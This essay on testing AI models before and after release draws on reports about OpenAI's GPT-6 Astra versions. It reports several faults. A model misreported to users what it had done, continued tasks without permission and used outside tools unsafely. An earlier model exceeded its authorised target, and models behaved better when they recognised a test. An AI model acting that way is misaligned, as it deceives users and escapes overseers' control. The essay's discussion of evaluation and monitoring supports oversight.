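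By September 2026, OpenAI required models like GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use them. GPT-6 Astra's system card has sections on hallucinations in conversations that users had flagged and on deception when a search tool is broken. It also includes results from outside evaluators.

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes two faults, based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. It was worse than its predecessor in both respects, although better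 at writing and at finishing difficult tasks unaided. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported its explanation.

These accounts show why a developer has to repeat every test for each new version. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the earlier model, OpenAI reported that the model never went beyond its authorised target in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48% of the time. The next version still had problems staying within its instructions. The accounts do not establish how far it fell short, or whether training on human ratings contributed.

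Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. A company knows its model best, but it loses money by holding a model back. Outside testers can provide a partial check. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the biosecurity group SecureBio found that an early variant, tested without its external filters, rarely refused a type of request it should have refused. OpenAI then supplied a corrected variant, which refused every such request (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). SecureBio had three weeks between first access and the public launch.

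A model that passes every test may still fail in use. If 300 test conversations contain no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%, since a model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. In a product with a million conversations a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. GPT-6 Astra did so often enough that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way, Transformer reported.

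Developers therefore need to keep checking the model after release and keep the previous version ready to restore. Users' complaints can reveal problems that the tests missed, though the people who complain are not a representative sample. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects mostly negative reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, many of them about its failure to work out what users wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the model's launch that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". A developer can estimate how common such a problem is by applying the same trait-by-trait tests to a random sample of conversations, with users' permission.
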